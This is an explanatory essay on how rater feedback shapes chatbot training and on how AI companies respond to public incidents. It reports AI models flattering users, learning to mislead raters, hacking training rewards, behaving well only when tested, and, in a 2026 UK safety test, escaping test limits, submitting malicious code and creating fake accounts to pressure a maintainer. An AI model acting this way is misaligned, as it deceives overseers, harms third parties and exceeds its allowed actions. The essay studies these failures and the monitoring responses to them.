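It also shows that the gap can close. Global warming ranked last of the 15 problems in the polls. Allen thought people would rank it much higher if they knew more, and suspected that concern was already rising. In June 1988, during a hot, dry summer, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that the warming had begun, and his testimony made front-page news.

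## How non-expert ratings shape what training corrects

Developers train chatbots directly on raters' judgements, so these judgements affect chatbots much faster than public concern, which can take years to become law. If raters overlook an error, the data look the same as if the error weren't there.

### From comparisons to a reward

A rater sees a prompt with two replies and picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices and use them to train a reward model, a separate model that takes in a prompt and a reply and outputs a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

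P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Developers adjust the reward model to make these predictions best fit the raters' choices. The predictions depend only on differences in scores, so a high score means that raters would probably prefer the reply to others, but the reply may still not be good.

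The chatbot then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually also limit how far the chatbot can drift from its earlier behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the ideal result of this compromise:

new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β × score),

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and β is how hard training pushes towards high scores. In this idealised picture, ratings can make existing behaviour more or less common, but a reply that the chatbot would never have given stays at zero.

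### One obvious error against two subtle ones

Suppose answer A contains one obvious error, which raters catch 90% of the time, and answer B contains two subtle errors, each of which raters catch 10% of the time. If an answer's score is minus the expected number of errors caught, A scores −0.9 and B scores −0.2. With that 0.7 difference, B wins about 67% of comparisons even though it contains twice as many errors.

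Answer C has no errors and scores 0. It beats A 71% of the time but B only 55% of the time. The table shows what training does to a chatbot that starts out giving all three answers equally often.

| Training pressure (β) | A: one obvious error | B: two subtle errors | C: no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| 5 | 1% | 27% | 73% |

Training removes the obvious error first. Under mild pressure, the answer with subtle errors becomes slightly more common because it takes over some of the share lost by the answer with the obvious error. Strong pressure makes the answer with subtle errors less common, but slowly.

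The result is worse if the question is too hard for the chatbot to ever produce C. If the chatbot starts out giving A and B equally often, training at β = 5 makes it give B 97% of the time. The average number of errors per answer rises from 1.5 to almost 2, but the number that raters catch falls from 0.55 to 0.22, so the chatbot appears to improve when judged by its ratings.

An error that raters don't notice has no effect on the score, however much harm it does.

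Real votes show a similar pattern. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) analysed 128,317 votes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website where users type a prompt, see replies from two anonymous models, and choose one, declare a tie or reject both. An AI judge scored each reply's accuracy from 0 to 10. Accuracy affected votes more than anything else, but mostly at the bottom of the scale. Among replies that were otherwise alike, one scoring 7 beat one scoring 3 in 73% of cases, but one scoring 10 beat one scoring 7 in only 57%. Length had a slightly larger effect than that last difference in accuracy, as a reply one standard deviation longer won 60% of the time.

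Voters may have noticed the smaller inaccuracies and not cared, so these figures don't show that they missed them. The AI judge also made mistakes, which could hide some of the voters' preference for accuracy.

### What raters miss

The best-known experiments on raters' mistakes used models that companies have since replaced. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to mark ten types of error in 900 replies and another group to rate the same replies for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Crowdworkers also agreed with one another far more about refusals than about facts, presumably because refusals are easier to spot than factual errors, which take work to check.

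In a further experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to make the models sound either confident or cautious, then checked a sample of replies for errors themselves. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for confident replies. Crowdworkers also rated confident replies higher in quality, though this may be because better replies tend to sound more confident.

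Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effects of training on this kind of approval. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Raters then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. The 35 people who judged the answers about passages, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes for each answer. Ten computing and electronics students had ten minutes for each program. All the raters earned more for correct judgements.

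| Task | Source of the reward | Change in answers approved | Change in wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Votes from Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | +23.5 points |
| Questions | Human judgements of similar answers | +6.0 points | +24.1 points |
| Programs | Two simple automated tests | +14.3 points | +18.3 points |

Training barely changed how often the models were correct. Afterward, they defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote programs that were harder to read and failed in ways the raters' own tests didn't catch. Rewarding approval is enough to make convincing errors more common, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive. The models had only about 7 billion parameters, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current chatbots.

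Neither experiment measured what raters believed about language models. Raters probably missed many of the errors because they lacked time. Even someone who knew exactly how a chatbot works would struggle to check an answer about a long passage in three minutes, and the students who approved faulty programs knew how to program.

Beliefs may matter more when raters could check something but don't think they need to. *Search Arena* (2025) collected over 12,000 public votes on chatbots that search the web and examined citations in about 800 conversations. On the Bradley–Terry scale, citations that supported the claim next to them had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones had 0.27, so voters rewarded both about equally. Someone who assumes a chatbot has read the page it cites has little reason to open the link, although voters may also just have been in a hurry.

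### When raters like the failure

Raters can easily see that a chatbot agrees with them, but they may not count it as a fault. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which 2,405 people received either sycophantic (excessively agreeable) or more critical advice about personal conflicts. Those who got the sycophantic advice became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends, but they trusted the source more and rated the advice more highly. The preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) puts the difference in quality ratings at 9% in two of the experiments.

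A reward model trained on such preferences could learn to favour agreement, and OpenAI attributed the flattery of a 2025 version of GPT-4o partly to short-term user feedback. Shapira and colleagues measured how common the problem is using factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. They used public reward models to score 64 generated replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers repeatedly picked the highest-scoring reply, sycophancy rose on those questions but fell on the rest, so human feedback can also reduce sycophancy.

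Raters' instructions and backgrounds also matter. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared three collections of human choices by subtracting how often people preferred the less agreeable reply from how often they preferred the more agreeable one.

| Collection | Who chose | Overall gap | Gap when the user made an invalid moral or personal claim |
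|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, choosing as if they had written the request | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of the website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Raters from five countries, in a study of diverse values | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

Much of the overall preference for agreement was harmless because the user was right. But in a category where users needed correcting, Arena's voters strongly favoured agreement, while Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred the less agreeable reply.

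The best evidence against blaming raters for sycophancy comes from open models whose developers released a version after each stage of training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests of sycophancy on three families of these models. Before preference training, the models had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had afterwards. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. Most of the behaviour came from pretraining and from the examples that developers chose for fine-tuning.

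In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that base models already leaned towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and leaned further if the person suggesting it was a professor. When the user merely objected, base models mostly kept their answers, while every model with later training gave way more often. Later training includes fine-tuning as well as preferences, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of ratings. It also conflicts with one of Yang and colleagues' tests, in which base models gave up correct answers more often than the later versions. That test used increasingly forceful rebuttals, with reasons and citations, which may explain the difference.

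Ratings probably strengthen sycophancy in some models without being its main source. The models in these stage-by-stage studies were small, and a company that trained its models more heavily on user approval could get a different result.

### Competing for public votes

Public votes can also influence developers through leaderboards such as Arena, where companies want their models to rank well. Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta privately tested 27 versions on Arena before releasing Llama 4. Companies could withhold poor scores, so testing many versions raised the best score they could publish. In an experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in training from 0% to 70% raised a model's win rate on Arena-style prompts from 23.5% to 49.9%. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, a competitor on the leaderboard, and their audit ends in April 2025.

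Votes depend partly on presentation. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes from a French government arena. Replies with more bold text and a more varied vocabulary were more likely to win, even after accounting for length and which model wrote them. Adjusting for presentation moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking, but the adjusted ranking did not clearly match independent tests of ability any better than the original. Good presentation may therefore be part of what makes an answer useful, and a developer who improves it isn't necessarily gaming the vote.

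Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes on models that had not changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of votes rejecting both replies rose by 1.7 points a month for the same pair of models, and individual voters became harsher too. But the stronger model's share of the remaining votes stayed flat in 2024, so there is no sign that experience made voters better at telling which answer was better.

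### What other kinds of feedback can reach

Companies supplement non-expert ratings by hiring experts, writing principles for AI judges to apply, running automated checks, and training on tasks with verifiable answers.

| Source of feedback | Failures it can reach | Failures it tends to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Non-expert ratings | Refusals, irrelevant replies, gross errors | Subtle errors, confident falsehoods, welcome flattery |
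| Expert ratings | Errors in the expert's own field | Errors outside that field or too slow to check |
| Written principles applied by an AI judge | Failures that somebody has described | Failures nobody thought to describe, and biases of the judge |
| Automated checks and verifiable tasks | Wrong code, mathematics or facts that a check covers | Bad advice, and anything the check leaves out |

Experts notice some things that the public misses. *SciArena* (2025) collected 20,832 votes from 102 published researchers on answers to questions about scientific literature. Supporting citations raised an answer's chance of winning, while irrelevant or contradictory ones lowered it. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that these judges preferred answers with fewer but more diverse citations. Longer answers also had a smaller advantage than in Search Arena. Expertise may not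 be the only reason for these differences, because the researchers had an hour of training and saw answers without the usual formatting.

Principles can cover risks that raters never encounter. A developer can tell an AI judge to penalise help with biological weapons before any user has asked for it. But the judge may interpret a principle badly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges whose instructions emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than it did when the instructions played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

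Developers can also target a known failure directly. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a user's false belief. The penalty would be just large enough to stop training from increasing such agreement. This method depends on detecting agreement reliably, which is difficult when a reply only hints at it. It also requires someone to have already recognised sycophancy as a problem.

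Training on verifiable tasks avoids some of these difficulties, since a confident tone doesn't affect a proof checker. But the result still depends on what the check covers. In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, the reward came from an automated check with two simple tests, which the models learned to pass without getting better at the task. Rewarding correct answers also doesn't necessarily improve behaviour elsewhere. Two of the model families that Yang and colleagues tested finished their training on verifiable tasks, and sycophancy scores rose after that stage in five of six comparisons. Three of those rises were under two points, but the largest was almost 12.

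A model that behaves well only when tested can satisfy a crowdworker, a professor, an AI judge and a proof checker if it treats training as a test. Better raters would catch more of the subtle errors in the example, but they can't penalise behaviour that doesn't occur while they are rating.

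## How AI companies respond to public incidents

After a public incident, a company must decide what to admit and what to fix while customers, reporters and lawyers are watching, whereas raters' choices change a chatbot without anyone outside the company noticing. What its staff already knew is the best clue to whether publicity started the work on a fix, sped it up or only revealed work already under way.

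### How often companies respond at all

*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed the 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025. Since 2023, the database's editors had tagged reports that seemed to contain an official response from a system's developer or deployer (the organisation that puts the system into use). They had tagged 163 reports, which covered 48 incidents. The researchers read these reports and found that only five contained a proactive official statement. The rest quoted a company that a journalist or regulator had approached, or described how victims, parents and lawmakers reacted.

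AI companies issued official statements about incidents such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay posting racist tweets within a day of its launch and Google's Gemini generating pictures of racially diverse Nazis. In these statements, the companies promised to improve but didn't explain what they had learned or what they would do differently.

Knowing who was responsible did not make a response more likely. Incidents in which one organisation both built and ran the system made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with a tagged response. Incidents in which neither the developer nor the deployer was known, mostly deepfakes, made up 9% of the database but 29% of those with a tagged response. The tagged reports on these incidents describe reactions from people other than the culprits. For example, parents, police and legislators all got involved when fake nude images of pupils reportedly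 circulated at a New Jersey high school.

Companies seemed to respond more fully when their systems harmed organisations than when they harmed individuals. Microsoft published a blog post after Tay offended users, but it opened an official investigation within a month when another of its systems harmed an organisation. Richards and colleagues call this evidence tentative, and it rests on a few cases. A missing tag doesn't show that a company did nothing, since it can fix a fault without telling anyone.

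*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj et al., 2026) counted responses by anybody, including courts and regulators. The researchers took one article for each of 9,705 entries in three incident databases and used a language model to extract any actions people had reportedly taken in response. The model found at least one action in 71% of the articles. The researchers then sorted the actions into 32 types, starting from an existing list of recommended safeguards. They had to add types such as switching off a feature, suing, paying compensation and denying responsibility. The added types accounted for 37–42% of all labels, depending on the database, so lists of recommended safeguards leave out much of what happens after an incident.

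Outright denial accounted for only 288 of about 24,000 labels. The researchers defined denial narrowly, excluding legal defences in lawsuits and cases where a company disputed technical details while fixing the problem. For most entries they used the first article linked to the incident, so the method favours quick, public responses and would usually miss a change made six months later. They also counted a promised repair the same as a finished one.

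Incidents rarely change what companies tell their investors. US-listed companies must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* checks whether their filings covered the type of risk involved in each of 1,901 incidents.

| Was the type of risk in the company's filings? | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Neither before nor after the incident | 50.0% |
| Both before and after | 44.5% |
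| Only after | 5.2% |
| Only before | 0.4% |

Only 1% of the incidents led a company to add text to its filings that addressed the specific product, technology or harm involved. General attention to AI seems to have had more effect than any single incident. As companies added many AI risks to their filings after ChatGPT's release, the share of incidents whose type of risk never appeared in filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026.

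The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. Google's parent company had already disclosed the type of risk involved when Gemini told a student to die. But it had not disclosed the risk that changes to Google's search algorithms could harm news sites, and it still didn't after such changes cut traffic to independent Turkish sites by 60–80%. Financial risk is a simpler explanation for this pattern than a preference for visible errors, because a customer can sue over a faulty product, whereas a harm spread across a whole society rarely gives anyone a claim. The study also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not filing such reports. Their own accounts of particular incidents are more informative.

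### The flattering update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of extreme flattery. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), ChatGPT praised a deliberately absurd business idea and endorsed one user's decision to stop taking medication. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

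OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. Willison (2025) criticised it as "relatively thin" and welcomed the much fuller account the company published on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

In its fuller account, OpenAI is unusually frank about what staff knew. They had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it, but no test before launch measured it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI followed the users' judgment over the expert testers' and launched the update.

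It later concluded that several changes had together caused the problem. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy.

Users liked the update in the trial but ridiculed it a few days later. One likely reason is that flattery is much easier to recognise when it is aimed at someone else. People in the trial judged replies to themselves, while people on social media judged replies to strangers.

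OpenAI's description of its release process is also evidence of which failures companies put first. Before the update, its tests for harm by malicious users could block a launch, and it checked its most advanced models for help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Tests for hallucination and deception mostly tracked progress and didn't directly block launches. So a risk that hardly any user had seen faced a stricter check than one of the best-known chatbot failures, the opposite of what we would expect if companies simply prioritized visible errors.

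After the incident, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, and give more weight to expert testers' impressions. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone outside to verify them. About a week later, OpenAI released GPT-5 and reported that, in a targeted test it had designed and scored itself, sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5.

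OpenAI staff were already discussing sycophancy before the publicity, and research on related problems was under way, so the publicity did not start the company's concern. It probably sped up the rollback, though OpenAI was also monitoring usage and might have acted within days anyway. Of the company's responses, the new tests are the most likely to have started because of the incident. OpenAI had known of the risk for some time without testing for it before launches, and within a week of the complaints it committed to doing so.

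### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT with almost no warning. Many users protested, and some described losing GPT-4o as losing a friend. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that subscribers would get GPT-4o back. Within a week, it was a standard option for all paying users, and OpenAI was making GPT-5 warmer because users had found it too formal.

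OpenAI knew about GPT-4o's weaknesses when it made this decision. On 4 August, it had acknowledged cases in which the model failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and its own test had found GPT-4o more sycophantic than GPT-5. Altman called the sudden removal of the old models a mistake because people had come to depend on them, but he also wrote that he didn't want AI to reinforce the delusions of users in a fragile state.

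The protest was about more than flattery. Some people had built GPT-4o into their work and had no time to adapt. A fault in the system that chose between versions of GPT-5 also made the new model seem less capable on its first day. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI brought back was not the one from the April update.

From September, OpenAI diverted some emotionally sensitive messages to other models, even when the user had chosen GPT-4o, which led to more complaints. In November, seven lawsuits focusing on GPT-4o alleged that ChatGPT had contributed to suicides and delusions. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February.

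OpenAI said it retired GPT-4o mainly because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates demand because free users could not choose the model. If 5% of users paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. OpenAI also argued that its newer models offered much of the warmth people had asked for. The lawsuits may also have influenced the decision, but nothing OpenAI published establishes that.

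Publicity clearly prompted the reversal. OpenAI changed its decision within about a day and later said it did so because of feedback from subscribers. As a result, a more sycophantic model stayed in use for another six months.

Anthropomorphism probably made the protest stronger. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a friend will grieve when it is replaced, and may most value the agreeableness that a safety tester counts as a failure. Public attention can therefore make a company less likely to fix a failure that every user can see. The protesters were also paying customers, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to listen to them regardless of how well they understood the model.

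### Distressed users and the suicide lawsuits

OpenAI was testing how its models responded to questions about suicide before any family sued it. In March 2025, it also published research with MIT on how people use ChatGPT for emotional support. But in its May account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI admitted that deeply personal advice had not been "a primary focus" and promised to make it a larger part of its safety work.

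In June, the *New York Times* reported on users whose delusions ChatGPT had encouraged, and OpenAI told the newspaper it was working to reduce the problem. In early August, OpenAI added reminders to take breaks and changed how ChatGPT handles personal dilemmas. Popchanovska and colleagues classify these changes as a response to criticism of how the company treated users in distress.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
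|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | Acknowledged, on the day Adam Raine's parents sued, that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and announced plans for parental controls |
| 16 September 2025 | Announced a system to estimate whether a user is under 18 |
| 29 September 2025 | Launched parental controls |
| 27 October 2025 | Published figures on distressed users and added new tests |
| January 2026 | Began to roll out age prediction in ChatGPT |

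Weaknesses that appear in long conversations are hard to find with ordinary tests, which often use a single question or a short exchange. A model could pass a test on suicide and still give dangerous replies after weeks of conversation with a teenager.

The October figures are the most informative result of this episode. OpenAI estimated how many of its weekly users showed signs of three kinds of distress. It also tested how often GPT-5 responded as the company wanted in difficult conversations about such distress, before and after an update. The user counts below assume 800 million weekly users.

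| Sign of distress | Share of weekly users | Approximate number | Acceptable replies before the update | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% | 91% |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% | 92% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% | 97% |

Before the update, GPT-5 did best on suicide, the only one of the three problems already in OpenAI's standard safety tests. It did much worse on psychosis and emotional attachment, which the company added to those tests only in October. This suggests that what a company measures strongly affects what it fixes, although it may also be easier to write clear rules about suicide.

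The scores are limited because OpenAI chose hard conversations on purpose and defined an acceptable reply itself, writing some of those definitions while it was improving the model. The clinicians who rated replies for the company agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. The user figures are estimates of rare events, and they don't show that ChatGPT caused the distress.

Character.AI changed more slowly. After Megan Garcia sued it in October 2024 over her son's death, the company announced that it had hired new heads of safety and content policy and more safety engineers, according to Popchanovska and colleagues. It took another year to announce that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. By then it faced several more lawsuits and a federal inquiry, and California had passed its first law on companion chatbots.

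The lawsuits sped up work that OpenAI had begun, and they may have started some of it. The Raine case can't have prompted the tests on suicide or the August reminders, because both came before it. Parental controls arrived about a month after the lawsuit and had played little part in the company's public plans before then. But regulators and state lawmakers were pressing for similar protections at the same time, so the lawsuit's own effect can't be isolated. With the distress figures, publicity mainly led OpenAI to reveal the scale of a problem that outsiders couldn't measure.

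OpenAI also denied in court that it was responsible for Raine's death. A company can fight a claim and still change the product involved, so its legal position doesn't reliably predict what it will change.

### The UK test in July 2026

No user complained about the next failure, which happened in July 2026 during a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran the exercise. It gave the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and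 UK AISI found no resulting harm.

The maintainer could see a suspicious contribution but couldn't tell that an AI model was trying to finish a test. The institute found out because its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. It stopped the runs within an hour and published its report a week later. The case is now listed in the AI Incident Database as *Incident 1633*. Ordinary users couldn't have identified this failure, and it reached the public record because the institute chose to publish.

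The conditions were unusual. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to complete without breaking the rules, and nobody had told the models to leave outside systems alone. But Mythos 5 also took unsanctioned actions in runs where it had the information it needed.

As reported in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic's first statement focused on how to evaluate capable agents safely. By October, the company was much blunter about the model, calling its behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). As with OpenAI's flattering update, the fuller explanation came later, but it took 11 weeks rather than a few days.

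Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes changes the company had made. This incident and three others that Anthropic had disclosed on 30 July led it to pause outside cyber tests of unreleased models. It also suspended its riskier training tasks for several weeks. It built a monitor that can block attempts to escape a test environment as they happen, and it asked outside testers to keep models off the internet by default and to state explicitly what is off limits.

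Much of Anthropic's work on the underlying causes predated the incident. The company traces much of the misbehaviour it sees to training tasks in which a model can earn a reward by cheating. In February it discarded three days of training after seeing signs of this, and in April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It had also described both relevant faults in earlier system cards: a tendency to explain away evidence that a test had reached the real internet, and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

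Anthropic tested the connection with cheating by training a model on 80 tasks that allowed it. In simulations, the model escaped its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before that training and several of the company's public models did not misbehave as much. This supports the explanation but does not establish that cheating caused the UK incident, and Anthropic doubts that it was the only cause.

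Public incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI exposed a similar mistake. Each company knew about the general problem but didn't check for it adequately where it did damage. OpenAI didn't test for sycophancy before launch, and Anthropic usually reviewed only a sample of its evaluation records, after the fact.

Publicity only revealed the work on training, which was already under way, but it probably prompted some of the new controls on testing. OpenAI's disclosure that its own models had escaped a test also led Anthropic to begin the investigation that resulted in its July disclosures. The audience that mattered was therefore another AI company, which understood the disclosure without needing a victim or a screenshot. Anthropic later had Claude review 9.2 million test transcripts that an initial scan had flagged, and found nothing similar or worse beyond four incidents, not counting the UK one.

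The three user-driven cases mostly led to changes in the product, including its instructions, choice of models, parental controls and the tests it had to pass. Anthropic mostly changed how it trains and tests models, which customers would hardly notice. This difference seems to reflect where each failure occurred more than how many people saw it. The speed of the response also depended on the type of fix. OpenAI could reduce the flattery in one night by rewriting an instruction, but an age-prediction system took months, and nobody has a quick way to make a model reliably honest.

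UK AISI also responded, by building a simulated version of the incident that it could safely run on new models. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes running the simulation on OpenAI's model before its release. With its cyber filters off, GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Nearly two months of publicity had led to a better test but had not improved the behavior of the model from the next company tested.

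Some fixes are also harder to verify than others. After OpenAI rolled back a ChatGPT update in April 2025, anyone could check whether the chatbot still praised bad ideas. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when the institute replayed its scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but said more often that they were being tested. The drop in attacks may mean that the newer models are safer, or only that they are better at recognising the test.

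## Whether attention to visible failures displaces work on less legible risks

A company that responds to a public incident may take staff away from other safety work. In November 2025, Wei Dai argued that fixing well-understood problems can do harm even if nobody changes jobs, because it brings forward the release of systems with worse problems. Dai was trying to explain an uneasy reaction to the news that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes the job as helping to design Claude's character. Dai had long wanted more philosophers to work on AI safety, but realised that which problems they worked on mattered a great deal.

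### Dai's argument step by step

1. Company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to release an AI system, or allow its release, while a safety problem they understand looks unsolved.
2. They may well release it despite a problem they don't understand.
3. Solving a problem they understand therefore removes a reason to wait, and the release comes sooner.
4. An earlier release leaves less time to solve the problems that nobody was waiting for.

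Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for preventing human extinction and similar catastrophes. Dai argues that making an obscure problem legible would be almost as good as solving it, because leaders would then wait for a solution. Dai also expects obscure problems to be short of researchers and money, since what confuses leaders will often confuse researchers and funders too.

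How much this matters depends on when leaders would release the system anyway. Suppose they release it once it is capable enough to be worth selling and the legible problems look solved. In a hypothetical timeline, the system is capable enough in year 3, ordinary staffing solves the legible problems in year 4, and the less legible ones take until year 6.

| Situation | Release | Less legible problems solved | Years of exposure to them |
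|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders wait for the legible problems | Year 4 | Year 6 | 2 |
| Leaders wait, but extra staff solve the legible problems by year 3 | Year 3 | Year 6 | 3 |
| The same, and what the staff learn speeds up the other work | Year 3 | Year 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Leaders don't wait, with or without extra staff | Year 3 | Year 6 | 3 |

Dai's worry is that extra staff add a year of exposure, which happens only if leaders wait for the legible problems to be solved. Otherwise, the extra staff do no harm and spare users a year with those problems. The added exposure is also limited, because the system wouldn't be ready until year 3, so solving the legible problems in year 2 wouldn't bring deployment any further forward.

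### Do leaders wait for problems they understand?

Attention to visible failures sometimes displaces work on less legible risks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers an October 2026 exchange in which Dario Amodei defended Anthropic's record against criticism from Nathan Calvin, an AI-safety advocate. Amodei listed safety measures that had cost the company money, including a delay to Mythos and strict biological safeguards. Calvin pointed out that the latest version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, drops the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Mowshowitz accepts that the measures were costly, but thinks other considerations forced the company to take several of them.

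Other cases fit Dai's first step badly. OpenAI knew that its models hallucinated and flattered users, but neither problem could directly block a launch before the GPT-4o episode. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, publicly called itself "MechaHitler". This failure was highly legible, but it didn't deter the Pentagon, a very cautious type of customer, from announcing a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million about a week later.

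Some of Dai's critics think leaders already understand the main dangers well enough and go ahead anyway because of profit, competition or ambition. On this view, explaining obscure problems to them would achieve little, and companies will adopt safety measures only once they become cheap. Dai is unsure how much of the problem comes from misunderstanding and how much from conflicting interests, but still expects explanation to help in some cases.

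Delaying a public release also does not stop a company from using the model internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that misaligned models are more likely to cause a catastrophe through the company's own use of them than through outside customers. If that is right, a company could delay a public release for months and still run most of the risk by using the model internally.

Leaders seem to delay releases over a few catastrophic risks that are easy to explain, such as help with biological weapons, and much less over everyday errors. This narrows Dai's argument considerably. Work on hallucinations or flattery probably doesn't bring releases forward by much, because those failures were hardly delaying them. Better biological safeguards could more plausibly let a company release a model sooner.

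### Problems that nobody is waiting for

Dai's examples of less legible problems are much more abstract than anything in an incident database. They include:

- **AI systems that are bad at philosophy.** People may come to rely on AI advisers for questions about what is worth wanting, and nobody has an agreed way to check the answers.
- **Unsolved questions in metaethics**, the study of what moral judgements are and whether they can be true. A very capable system that acted on a wrong answer could do lasting damage while following its instructions.
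- **The effect of power on people.** An AI that obeys its user perfectly could still lead to disaster if the power it provides corrupts that user.
- **Conflicts between human values**, which remain even if every AI does exactly what its owner wants.

Compared with these, the risk that a model behaves well only when tested is fairly legible, at least to the companies. In its risk report, Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. It has since released several new models.

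This case is awkward for Dai's argument. If Anthropic's leaders understood the problem, they went ahead anyway, contrary to the first step of that argument. If they didn't, a description in the company's own report wasn't enough to make the problem legible. Part of the difficulty is that Dai describes legible problems as ones leaders understand, then infers that leaders would hold back because of them. A fair test would need evidence of what leaders understood that is independent of what they did, such as internal documents written before the decision.

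A sceptic might also suspect that some problems are obscure because they don't matter much. If people have discussed a problem for years and nobody can plausibly explain how it would lead to catastrophe, perhaps it wouldn't. This objection is somewhat persuasive for the most esoteric items in Dai's writings, but less so for problems that few people have studied. Theoretical worries can also become real, as has happened over the past ten years with models recognising when they are being tested.

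As a fallback for problems that are hard to explain, Dai suggests that leaders could accept that there are probably important problems they don't understand, and so avoid making irreversible decisions just because the ones they do understand look solved. That would require less teaching, but a company under competitive pressure is unlikely to delay a product because of problems that nobody can describe.

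### Whether legible work helps with the rest

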